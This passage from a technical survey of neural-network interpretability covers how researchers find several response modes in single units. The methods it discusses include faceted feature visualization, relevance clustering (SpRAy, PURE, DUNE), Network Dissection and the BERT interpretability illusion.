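Hidden units have no labels, so for each one Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images that activated it most out of 50,000 validation photographs, and clustered them by their codes in the unit's layer. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer up, the facets differed more and more, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the whole view, such as a close-up of one ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches.

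The lack of facets in the first layer is unsurprising, since a weighted sum has only one best input of a given norm. The increase in facets in higher layers is harder to judge, because the researchers hand-picked the examples to show variety.

### Whether the starting image decides the result

If each search only sharpened its starting image, the facets would come from the clustering and would reveal little about the unit. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues picked two photographs of the same class from different clusters, made eight intermediate images that fade from one to the other, and started a search from each.

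One series ran from a photograph of large ostrich heads against a blue sky to one of whole ostriches on a grassy plain. The searches settled on one kind of scene or the other instead of a mixture, as expected if the two facets were separate peaks with a boundary between their basins. The starting image did not fix the details, since even a search that began from an unblended photograph redrew the main subject and added more ostriches.

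However, a photograph of a facet does not always lie in that facet's basin, so a search that starts from it can produce something else. One series for the "fishing reel" unit began with a fisherman against water and sky, but the first two searches produced a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only in the third. Another series ran from a photograph of a stuffed pepper to one of a cut-open pepper, and the searches seemed to produce whole peppers from both.

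Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations for why the search produced whole peppers instead of stuffed ones. The two kinds share so many details, such as shiny skin, that the starting image may not have steered the search strongly enough toward stuffed peppers. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may have a much larger basin because they are more common in the training data. If the unit ignores stuffing, the whole pepper correctly shows what it detects, but if whole peppers only have the larger basin, the search has missed a kind of input that the unit also detects. One could test whether the unit responds to stuffing by covering it in real photographs and measuring whether the unit's activation falls.

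For output classes and convolutional layers, the finished pictures generally stayed close to their starting images. This makes them hard to interpret even when they look convincing. Suppose a pepper unit responds to shape and shine but ignores colour. A search that starts from a blurred pepper would keep that pepper's colour, whether red or green, because the gradient would not change it. The pictures would correctly show that peppers of both colours activate the unit, but not whether the unit handles them as separate cases.

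The user also sets k, the number of clusters, by hand, so the method would return ten pictures whether the photographs formed two natural groups or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number automatically as an open question.

### One concept or several: the turtle and the scuba diver

In the sixth and seventh layers, the starting image often made almost no difference. For one sixth-layer neuron, the search produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it began from an average of human faces or automobiles.

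The 15 photographs that activated this neuron most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". If so, the neuron responds to one concept with several facets. But the top 1,000 photographs also included bells, human faces and trucks, which would make the neuron polysemantic.

The longer list is weak evidence. The validation set has only 50 photographs per label, so any list of 1,000 must cover at least 20 labels, however specialized the unit is. At most 50 of the top 1,000 photographs for the "ostrich" unit can have the right label, and its clusters did include leopards and lizards. When the researchers started a search for this unit from an average of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, they still got ostriches. The trucks may likewise be inputs to which the turtle neuron responds only weakly. (Shorter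 lists of 25 to 150 photographs did not noticeably improve the pictures of hidden units, though.)

Nguyen and colleagues also made heatmaps of the pixels responsible for the neuron's activation. These highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks, bells, heads and wheels, and most of the images contained a circular outline vaguely like goggles. The neuron might respond to this simple shape, in which case a round outline on dry land should activate it. If it instead detects "something underwater", an empty underwater scene should be enough. The researchers left open which kind of detector it was.

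The same ambiguity appears in newer work on image generators. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared single channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had extracted from the same layer. The images synthesized for one channel showed a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call this channel polysemantic, although every example was an animal. The dataset examples for one SAE feature shared no object or texture, but all were composed along the same diagonal, and the synthesized images showed strokes running that way. They call this feature monosemantic. These labels seem to depend partly on whether an observer can name what the examples share.

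The diagonal was hard to see from the examples alone, which also shows that a visualization can help explain a varied set of examples. But the method still has the problem of starting images, because its searches collapsed into noise unless they began from an image that the generator had made while the researchers artificially boosted the feature. The synthesized images for the diagonal feature reached activations of 7 to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation, so they may not show what the feature does in practice.

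*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to judge whether a single visual feature explains all of a neuron's top-activating images. Many neurons can be rated in the same way, but the model can judge only the images it receives. It might well answer "underwater" for the turtle neuron's top 15 photographs, but it could call the same neuron polysemantic if given a longer list that includes trucks.

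### Methods that ask for several pictures

#### Switching off part of the network

Wei, Zhou and colleagues tried to draw different "styles" of one class in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), a year before Nguyen and colleagues. They too grouped the photographs of a class by their seventh-layer codes. For each group, they let the gradient pass only through the seventh-layer units that were active for that group. The resulting images showed the object in the group's style, for example from a particular angle or at a particular scale.

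They also switched off random halves of the units in the sixth and seventh layers. Different random halves produced objects in different poses or layouts, while starting from different noise had less effect on the style. The demonstration has few examples, but it suggests one reason repeated random starts often give the same picture: the routes through the network stay the same.

The method needs photographs of the class to form the groups, and a database of natural image patches to keep the colours realistic. It also maximizes the score of a network with some units removed, and the full network might give the resulting picture a lower score. A style therefore counts as a response mode of the class unit only if the picture also excites that unit in the full network. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the method had shown only two facets per unit.

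#### Rewarding differences

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* needs no example photographs. It measures how much the images differ in the combinations of channels they activate in some layer. For each image, the method computes a table called a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of [ activation of channel i at (x, y) × activation of channel j at (x, y) ].

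An entry is large when the two channels are active at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table keeps track of which channels occur together but discards where in the image this happens. If vec(G_a) is the table for image a written out as one long list of numbers, the diversity term is

C = − Σ over a, Σ over b ≠ a of [ vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖) ].

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two images' tables, which is 1 when the tables are proportional. Four identical images make 12 ordered pairs, each with a similarity of 1, so C is −12. If no two of the images activate any of the same channels, C is 0. The search maximizes C together with the unit's activation.

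Adding a diversity term can correct a label that is too narrow. For one InceptionV1 neuron, an ordinary visualization showed eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the images made with the diversity term had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, which suggested that the neuron mainly responds to fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For the cat-and-car neuron, images made with the term showed cats, foxes and cars.

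The user doesn't need to know the facets beforehand, but has to choose how many images to make, which layer to compare them in and how heavily to weight the diversity term. The term can create differences that don't matter to the unit, so a suspicious detail needs to be checked by removing it and measuring the activation again. The differences also may not match the groups a person would choose. For a neuron that responds to balls, the images showed several types of ball but did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

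#### Choosing the facet in advance

An observer who already has a facet in mind can direct the search toward it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. Many of CLIP's neurons respond to a subject in several forms, much like the brain's Halle Berry neuron. One responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or in a comic. A single picture is unlikely to show all of these well.

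The method, faceted feature visualization, starts with a collection of images on a theme such as faces. A simple classifier called a linear probe learns to tell these images from ordinary ones using the activations in a lower layer, and its weights w indicate which of that layer's features are typical of the theme. If g(x) stands for the lower-layer activations on image x, and f for the calculation that turns them into the neuron's activation, the search maximizes

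f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ).

The first part is ordinary activation maximization. In the second part, ⊙ multiplies each lower-layer activation by the neuron's sensitivity to it, to estimate how much that feature contributes to the neuron. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 contributes 6 if the neuron's sensitivity to it is 3, and nothing if the sensitivity is 0. The second part therefore rewards images that excite the neuron through features typical of the theme. Goh and colleagues found that a simpler version, which rewards the theme's features whether or not they affect the neuron, gave much worse pictures.

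OpenAI published pictures of CLIP neurons for the themes text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature. The user must think of a theme and collect images for it, so a facet that nobody suspects gets no picture. A picture is also weak evidence by itself, because the objective rewards matching the theme as well as activating the neuron. Goh and colleagues got more direct evidence for the text facet by rendering English words as images and recording which ones activated each neuron most.

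The text facets also affected the model's decisions. Goh and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular kinds of text and printed such text eight times across ordinary photographs. The word "trash" changed the answer of a classifier built on CLIP to "waste container" for 95.4 percent of 1,000 test images, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4 percent. Someone who had seen only photographs of piggy banks among the neuron's top examples would have had no reason to expect "$$$" to have this effect.

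Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and rated 38 as interpretable, nine as polysemantic with interpretable facets and three as uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent, even if one accepts all their ratings. One neuron responds to waste containers and the word "garbage", but also to necklaces. They also found an "underwater" neuron that contributes to recognizing several water-related classes. This makes the "something underwater" reading of the older turtle neuron more plausible, although the two neurons are from different networks.

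Weaker activations revealed more of what a neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the researchers sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, also activated the neuron, but less strongly.

#### Matching real photographs

The more recent *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) largely replaces maximizing activation with a search for an image whose hidden-layer activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class, the reference images are 50 random photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, they are the photograph patches that activate it most.

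The method compares activations one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the synthesized image, and that sorting each reference image's activations and averaging them across images gives 0, 2 and 4. The method matches the values by rank, so the 5 gets a target of 4, the 3 a target of 2 and the 1 a target of 0. Gradient steps then change the image to reduce the squared differences. The values can occur anywhere in the image, but their overall distribution has to be realistic. A picture covered in dozens of eyes is penalized because it has far more high values in eye-detecting channels than real photographs do.

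For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit. Otherwise the picture for a neuron that detects beaks might contain grass, only because many bird photographs do.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize than earlier ones. For the classifier ResNet50, a separate CLIP model identified the intended class in 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures, compared with 12.9 percent of those from MACO, a leading earlier method, and 69.1 percent of real photographs. VITAL still gave poor results for complex scenes such as "vacuum cleaner".

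Görgün and colleagues show several modes by clustering the reference images and making a separate picture for each cluster. They used ten clusters for each of three ImageNet classes, and the pictures covered the different groups of photographs. For hidden channels, they split 1,000 highly activating patches with k-means. One ResNet50 channel responded to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and race cars, and a third to submarines, lotion and bulbuls, a type of songbird. MACO had mixed such concepts in a single picture. The method still misses any mode whose patches are not among the top 1,000.

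The drawback of this realism is that the pictures show how the network represents typical photographs of a class, but not necessarily what raises the class score. In the standard version for classes, the method compares only hidden-layer activations with those of the reference photographs and doesn't use the class score in its search. Two classifiers with the same hidden layers but different last-layer weights would therefore get the same pictures, even if one recognized horses by their heads and the other by the grass.

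An experiment by Görgün and colleagues supports this concern. When they added 20 images from other classes to the references, CLIP's accuracy on the pictures fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 percent of the pictures to the intended class. A high score from the network under study therefore does not guarantee that the reference images were well chosen.

### Several cues behind one class score

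An image classifier may give the same label to photographs that look alike to a person, but for different reasons. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 labelled photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a small line of text near a corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that one classifier relied on the tag to recognize many of these pictures. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type of system that is not a deep neural network but also computes a score for each class.

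A list of the photographs with the highest horse scores would not have exposed the problem, since the tagged photographs also show horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore looked at which pixels produced each score, using layer-wise relevance propagation. In a neural network, this method starts with the class score and passes it backward, dividing the relevance R_j of each unit among the units that feed it:

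R_i = Σ over j of [ z_ij / Σ over i of z_ij ] R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the first source gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets 2. The total stays the same at every step, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score. (The Fisher vector model needs its own version of the rule.)

Inspecting thousands of such heatmaps by hand would be slow. The researchers' method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering also computes a series of numbers called eigenvalues. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which helps the user choose how many clusters to look for. K-means with a fixed k does not provide this guidance.

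For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, the classifier relied on the source tag. These formed separate groups because the tag appeared in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs, so the number of groups can differ from the number of cues.

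Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the tag directly. Removing it from horse pictures greatly lowered the model's horse score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which show which parts of an image affected the score but not what about those parts mattered. In the horse-and-rider group, for example, a heatmap cannot show whether the model would recognize a horse without a rider.

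The output of a deep network trained on the same collection hardly changed when the researchers removed the tag, but the network had a different shortcut for "aeroplane". The researchers had padded the edges of the photographs to make the square inputs the network needed, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. One cluster of heatmaps concentrated on this padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

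*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, describes a "strategic cluster graph" that places images close together if the same concepts were important for their classification, even if the network's codes for them are quite different. Applied to misclassified images, the graph shows which strategies led a model to label them "lemon".

*Cluster Paths* (2025) instead groups images by their activations in successive layers. Its test network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with a coloured patch that showed which animal it was. When the colours no longer matched the animals, accuracy fell to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. The groups divided almost entirely by patch colour instead of by animal, which exposed the shortcut. This was an easy case because one cue dominated. A cue that affects a fifth of the images, like the source tag, would be harder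 to find.

Another approach is to list possible cues first and then test them. *SpurLens* (2025) did this for language models that accept images. GPT-4 suggested 32 objects or settings that might accompany each of 100 ImageNet classes, and the study measured how much better each model recognized the class when the cue was present. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the cue with the largest effect was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for two more. The effects ranged from 5.3 to 22 percentage points. The strongest cue for a class can therefore vary from model to model. Because these are differences in the models' answers, they do not show that one internal unit responds to all the cues.

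*UNBOX* (2026) looks for cues without access to a classifier's training data or internal activations. It repeatedly rewrites a text description to raise the probability that the classifier gives to a class. For "baseball player", the search found that the classifier relied more on outdoor sports surroundings than on anything specific to baseball, and for "horizontal bar" it found a response to straight lines in general. Because the search follows whatever raises the probability most, it could, like activation maximization, find the strongest cue for "horse" and still miss the hurdles.

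## Taking one unit apart by activation level and by cause

Clustering the photographs that activate a unit most can reveal several response modes, but it leaves out weaker responses and doesn't show what in the network made the unit respond. Two other kinds of experiment address these gaps, one by describing the unit's responses at every level of activation and the other by tracing each response back to the earlier units that caused it.

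### Labels for the strongest activations

Network Dissection labels a convolutional channel by comparing its activations with photographs whose regions already have labels, such as "car" or "sky". As La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco explain in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), the method first finds the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the channel's activations exceed across the whole dataset. In each photograph x, the positions above this threshold form a mask M(x). The method compares this mask with S(x, C), the region labelled with concept C, and chooses the concept with the highest intersection over union:

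IoU(C) = Σ over x of |M(x) ∩ S(x, C)| / Σ over x of |M(x) ∪ S(x, C)|.

For example, if the mask covers 100 pixels, the cars cover 300, and 80 pixels belong to both, the score for "car" is 80/(100 + 300 − 80), or 0.25.

Compositional Explanations, a later method by Mu and Andreas, allows formulas such as "cat OR car" or "water AND NOT blue", so it can describe a unit with two equally strong modes. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method adds one concept at a time and keeps a few of the best formulas at each step, usually stopping at three concepts.

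An OR in the formula is only weak evidence of a second mode. Suppose the formula's regions and the unit's mask have an intersection of I pixels and a union of U pixels, and a new concept covers c pixels outside the formula's regions, i of them inside the mask. Adding the concept changes the score from I/U to (I + i)/(U + c − i), which is higher when i/(c − i) is greater than I/U. In ResNet18, a small image classifier, La Rosa and colleagues measured an average IoU of only 0.08 for the formulas. At that level, a new concept raises the score if just over 7 percent of the c pixels it adds are inside the mask. The formulas also overlapped with only 15 percent of the area where the units were strongly active, so they left most of even the strongest responses unexplained.

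### Labels for the whole range

Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method from La Rosa and colleagues, repeats this search at lower levels of activation. It divides a unit's nonzero activations into five clusters with k-means and finds the best formula for the range of values each cluster spans. The researchers also derived an upper limit on each formula's score that is quick to compute, so the search can skip formulas that cannot be the best. This reduced the number of formulas scored in full from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

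With the invented activations of 10 for cats and 8 for cars, the cat-and-car neuron might get the label "cat" in its top range and "car" in the next. One real neuron in ResNet18 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific contexts as the activation rose, which was a common pattern. Lower activations tended to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and often occurred around the object that produced the highest activations. A weaker response may therefore come from the surroundings of that object rather than being a separate mode.

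The results for the five ranges show why low activations need care:

| Range | Average IoU | Units with an unspecialized label | Predictions that changed when the range was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

"Unspecialized" labels are mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", that recur across many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the algorithm on untrained networks, it produced such labels in every activation range. They concluded that the algorithm defaults to these labels when activations are random. The range with the best IoU is therefore the least meaningful, because large areas overlap a good deal by chance.

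The meaningless activations are the ones near zero, which are not always the lowest. One layer of another network, DenseNet161, has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. In that layer, 95 percent of units had unspecialized labels in the middle range, compared with only 5 percent in the most negative range and 5 percent in the most positive. A unit like this may respond to something specific with a strongly negative activation, which a search for its highest activation would miss.

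The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the network uses the lower ranges. The researchers masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction. Masking any of the five ranges changed some predictions, so looking only at the top activations misses part of what the network uses. The test does not confirm the labels, since masking the lowest range changed 9.7 percent of predictions even though its labels were nearly always meaningless. The ranges also differ in how many activations they contain. Masking only the top 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent of predictions, as many as masking the whole second range, so the strongest activations probably still have the most effect per activation.

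La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85 percent of them polysemantic across the full range. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent when they considered only the highest activations. The lower ranges need not be any more mixed than the top one to explain the increase, because a unit now counted as polysemantic if any of the five ranges contained unrelated concepts. If each range had an independent 31 percent chance of containing them, 84 percent of units would have at least one such range. La Rosa and colleagues themselves call their judgements subjective.

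Dividing a unit by activation level cannot separate two modes with the same level. It also depends on the labels in the dataset, because an unlabelled concept cannot appear in a formula.

### Sorting responses by their causes

Two inputs can produce the same activation through different earlier units. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this difference to separate response modes without any labels. Their method resembles SpRAy, but instead of pixel heatmaps it clusters contributions from the layer just below the unit:

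1. Collect the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, estimate the contribution of every unit in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the unit under study is to it.
3. Divide the 100 lists of contributions into two groups with k-means.
4. Treat the centre of each group as a "virtual" neuron, and assign any new image to the nearest centre.

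In ResNet-50, the method split one neuron's responses into lipstick and wild boar, and another's into printed letters and orcas. Other neurons, such as one for chains, had no clear division. Some seemed to have three modes, which a split into two groups could not separate properly.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their method, which clusters images by contributions, with an earlier one that clusters them by all the activations in the unit's own layer. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Their method gave more consistent groups in all three networks they tested. The whole layer's activations also reflect things in the image that don't affect the unit. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the earlier method placed some images far apart because of unrelated objects such as aeroplanes or boats.

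However, CLIP similarity is a questionable standard. One ResNet-50 neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. The dogs and windmills were separate according to CLIP but not according to the contributions. If the neuron really detects triangles, a method that agreed with CLIP would score better but describe the neuron less accurately.

### Replacing one unit with several

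The virtual neurons only sort images and leave the network unchanged, whereas *DUNE* replaces the unit with several working subunits whose activations add up to the original. It applies to units that compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If unit j in that layer has activation q_j and a connection with weight w_j, its contribution is exactly w_j q_j, so the method needs no gradient. It scales each list of contributions to the same length, so that only the proportions matter, and then clusters the lists.

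It clusters with HDBSCAN, which finds densely packed groups. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN determines the number of groups itself and can leave out scattered points. Each cluster becomes a subunit. If a connection contributes much more to some clusters than to the rest, the subunits for those clusters share its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits get equal parts of the weight.

Suppose the cat-and-car neuron receives input from units for whiskers, headlights and edges, with weights of 2, 2 and 1. A cat activates these units at 4, 0 and 2, and a car at 0, 3 and 2. The contributions are (8, 0, 2) for the cat and (0, 6, 2) for the car, which add up to 10 and 8. The cat subunit gets the whole whisker weight, the car subunit gets the whole headlight weight, and each gets half of the edge weight. The cat now produces 9 in the cat subunit and 1 in the car subunit, while the car produces 1 and 7. The totals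 are still 10 and 8, so later layers receive the same input as before.

The main experiment used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. For each neuron, the researchers clustered the 400,000 strongest responses out of about 2.6 million image patches. This is roughly the top 15 percent, so it includes much weaker responses than the top 0.5 percent used by Network Dissection. Each cluster needed at least 1,000 members, so a mode that accounted for less than 0.25 percent of the clustered responses could not get its own subunit.

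The number of subunits depends on the clustering settings, so it is not a count of the neuron's modes. A smaller minimum cluster size produces more subunits, and the researchers adjusted their settings to average about eight per neuron, to match the size of the SAEs in the comparison.

The measures of interpretability include a coherence score and a prediction score. The coherence score measures how similarly the network represents the 100 images that activate a unit most. A score of 100 means it represents them identically. The prediction score, a correlation multiplied by 100, measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, including those that activate it weakly.

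| Units | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Random split of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 84.3% |
| Split by contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 84.3% |
| Split by contributions, HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |

The random split is the most informative comparison because it produces just as many subunits, but they are hardly easier to interpret than the original neurons. The improvement must therefore come from the pattern of contributions. The choice of clustering algorithm matters less, since HDBSCAN gave more coherent subunits but k-means did slightly better on prediction. Even the highest of these correlations, about 0.36, is modest, so a single concept leaves much of a subunit's behaviour unexplained.

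The method's results varied between networks. In ConvNeXtV2, another image network, it raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7 but the prediction score only from 18.2 to 18.5. In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, descriptions of the subunits predicted where they would be active better than descriptions of the original neurons did (75.9 against 62.1), but several SAEs did better still. In another test, a language model had to pick out the one passage that did not belong with four that activated the unit. The score rose only from 20.3 to 20.8 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers counted only strong activations as active, it rose to 38.3 percent.

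### What an exact split adds

Even a random split leaves accuracy unchanged, so the unchanged accuracy does not prove that the subunits match real concepts. An exact split is still stronger evidence than a clustering of pictures, because it has to account for the unit's whole behaviour. Clustering 100 pictures does not affect the network's output, so the output cannot show that the clustering is wrong. Subunits have definite activations on every input, so researchers can check them on new images and switch them off one at a time.

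An exact split also preserves responses that the clustering examples missed. Suppose cars excite the original neuron, but no car was among the examples used for clustering. At least one subunit must still respond to cars, because the subunits add up to the original. That subunit might be labeled "cat", but a search of its activations could find the response to cars. An SAE reproduces activations only approximately, so it could leave that response out.

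*DUNE* tests switching subunits off in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. For 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it, the researchers found the subunits that made the model more likely to say the object was present. They set these to zero and asked the model for a new description. The object disappeared from 69 percent of the descriptions, and 56 percent of the other objects remained. Doing the same with whole neurons removed the object in only 19 percent of cases, while 78 percent of the other objects remained. Stronger interventions on whole neurons removed the object more often, but none of the tested settings balanced removing the object with keeping the others as well as switching off subunits did.

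The subunits therefore give more precise control than the neurons they came from, though the separation is far from complete. In one example, suppressing the subunits for "car" also removed the windshield and the intersection from the description. In another, the description changed from a pizza to a flatbread, which suggests the model kept part of its representation of the food.

### When different concepts share a route

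Both methods rely on the assumption that different concepts reach a unit through different earlier units. The comparison with random splits supports this as a general tendency, but different concepts can arrive through the same earlier units, and a single concept can arrive through several different sets of them.

A network can compute a single concept through several pathways. For example, InceptionV1's unit for dog heads facing either way could have two clusters of contributions, one for each pathway, and splitting the unit would separate two facets of one concept. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar problem in two ResNet-50 neurons. Photographs of a single class, lacewings for one neuron and buckeyes for the other, had such similar contributions that they dominated the clustering, and the resulting groups did not match those found using CLIP. Two clusters can therefore show that a unit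 has two response modes, but not that it is polysemantic.

Different concepts can also activate a unit through the same earlier units, particularly when those are polysemantic themselves. If one earlier unit already responded to both cats and cars, it might contribute 10 for a cat and 8 for a car. These contributions become identical when scaled to the same length, so no clustering algorithm could separate them. Superposition makes such mixing more likely. Both methods use contributions from only one layer back, so they would miss a distinction in still earlier layers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering contributions across the whole circuit, which could help.

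One way to examine the assumption is to form the groups first and then measure the routes. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) collects the image patches that most activate a neuron, from photographs that the network assigns to one class. It groups the patches by their average activations in the previous layer, and chooses the number of groups using a score for how well separated they are. It then calculates each earlier neuron's importance separately for each group, as a share of the total. An earlier neuron might have a weight of 0.6 for one group and 0.1 for another, which would indicate different routes. Similar weights across all groups would indicate a shared route.

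This is only a partial check, because the groups also come from the previous layer's activations and so are likely to differ in their contributions. The check is also restricted to one class, so Cao and colleagues could not use it to compare cats with cars.

Contributions could still help settle the dispute over the cat-and-car neuron. If Cammarata is right about the V shape, cats and cars should activate the neuron through many of the same earlier units. Two clusters of contributions would count against the V shape and are what we should see if *Zoom In* was right. A single cluster would be harder to interpret, since the earlier units might themselves respond to both cats and cars.

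## Language models: descriptions that change with the text searched

Splitting a unit by its causes still starts with a set of examples, which researchers who study language models can draw from many collections of text. The collection they choose can completely change what a unit seems to detect. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, a language model from Google, converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

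### One neuron and four collections of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages compiled for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then looked at the top-activating sentences from each collection separately.

The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". The top question-answering passages described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. The top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt that it described the neuron.

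To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were a neuron's top-activating ones or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the 25 top-activating sets, but in only 14 percent of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. This average is rough, because only five to eight of the 25 sets came from each collection, so the annotators apparently judged few neurons on all four.

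The annotators also judged 33 sets of top sentences for random directions. A random direction is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons, so training has not given it any particular function. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of these sets, about the same as for the neurons.

### Patterns in the unit or in the data

The result for random directions suggests that much of the pattern comes from how BERT arranges sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four collections occupy different regions of the 768-dimensional space, so a simple linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, and that topic differs from region to region.

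The researchers distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. For a global concept, sentences about mathematics become more common along some direction from any starting point. For a dataset-level concept, this happens only within the region that one dataset occupies. For a local concept, the sentences form a cluster, but they don't keep becoming more common along any direction.

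To look for global and dataset-level concepts, the researchers divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next, which would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs passed this test, but only 1.9 percent passed in all four collections, so most trends were specific to some of them. If the trends were independent across collections, only about 0.5 percent of pairs would have passed in all four, so some global concepts probably exist. The pairs that passed in all four mostly involved very common words such as "can" and "is".

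The evidence for local concepts is weaker. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a neuron's top sentences resembled each other in the way that nearest neighbours do. The average was 0.026 for neurons with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are very low.

A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. The most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted even when the researchers removed the most unusual 10 percent.

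The neurons may still have several response modes, since even a random direction can. The experiment does not show whether BERT uses these modes, because the researchers did not change any neuron and measure the effect on the model's output. The neurons they studied are also the outputs of a whole layer, where no function like ReLU acts on each number separately, so there is little reason to expect BERT's features to align with them. Neurons inside a layer might be more meaningful than random directions.

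Combining the four collections would not have solved the problem. For 62 percent of the pairs of collections, each of the top ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a single top-ten list for both would have shown only one collection's pattern.

### One description for each neuron

In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the reading of top examples by using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran 50,000 texts through the small model and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4 then received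 only the description and predicted the neuron's activations on other texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

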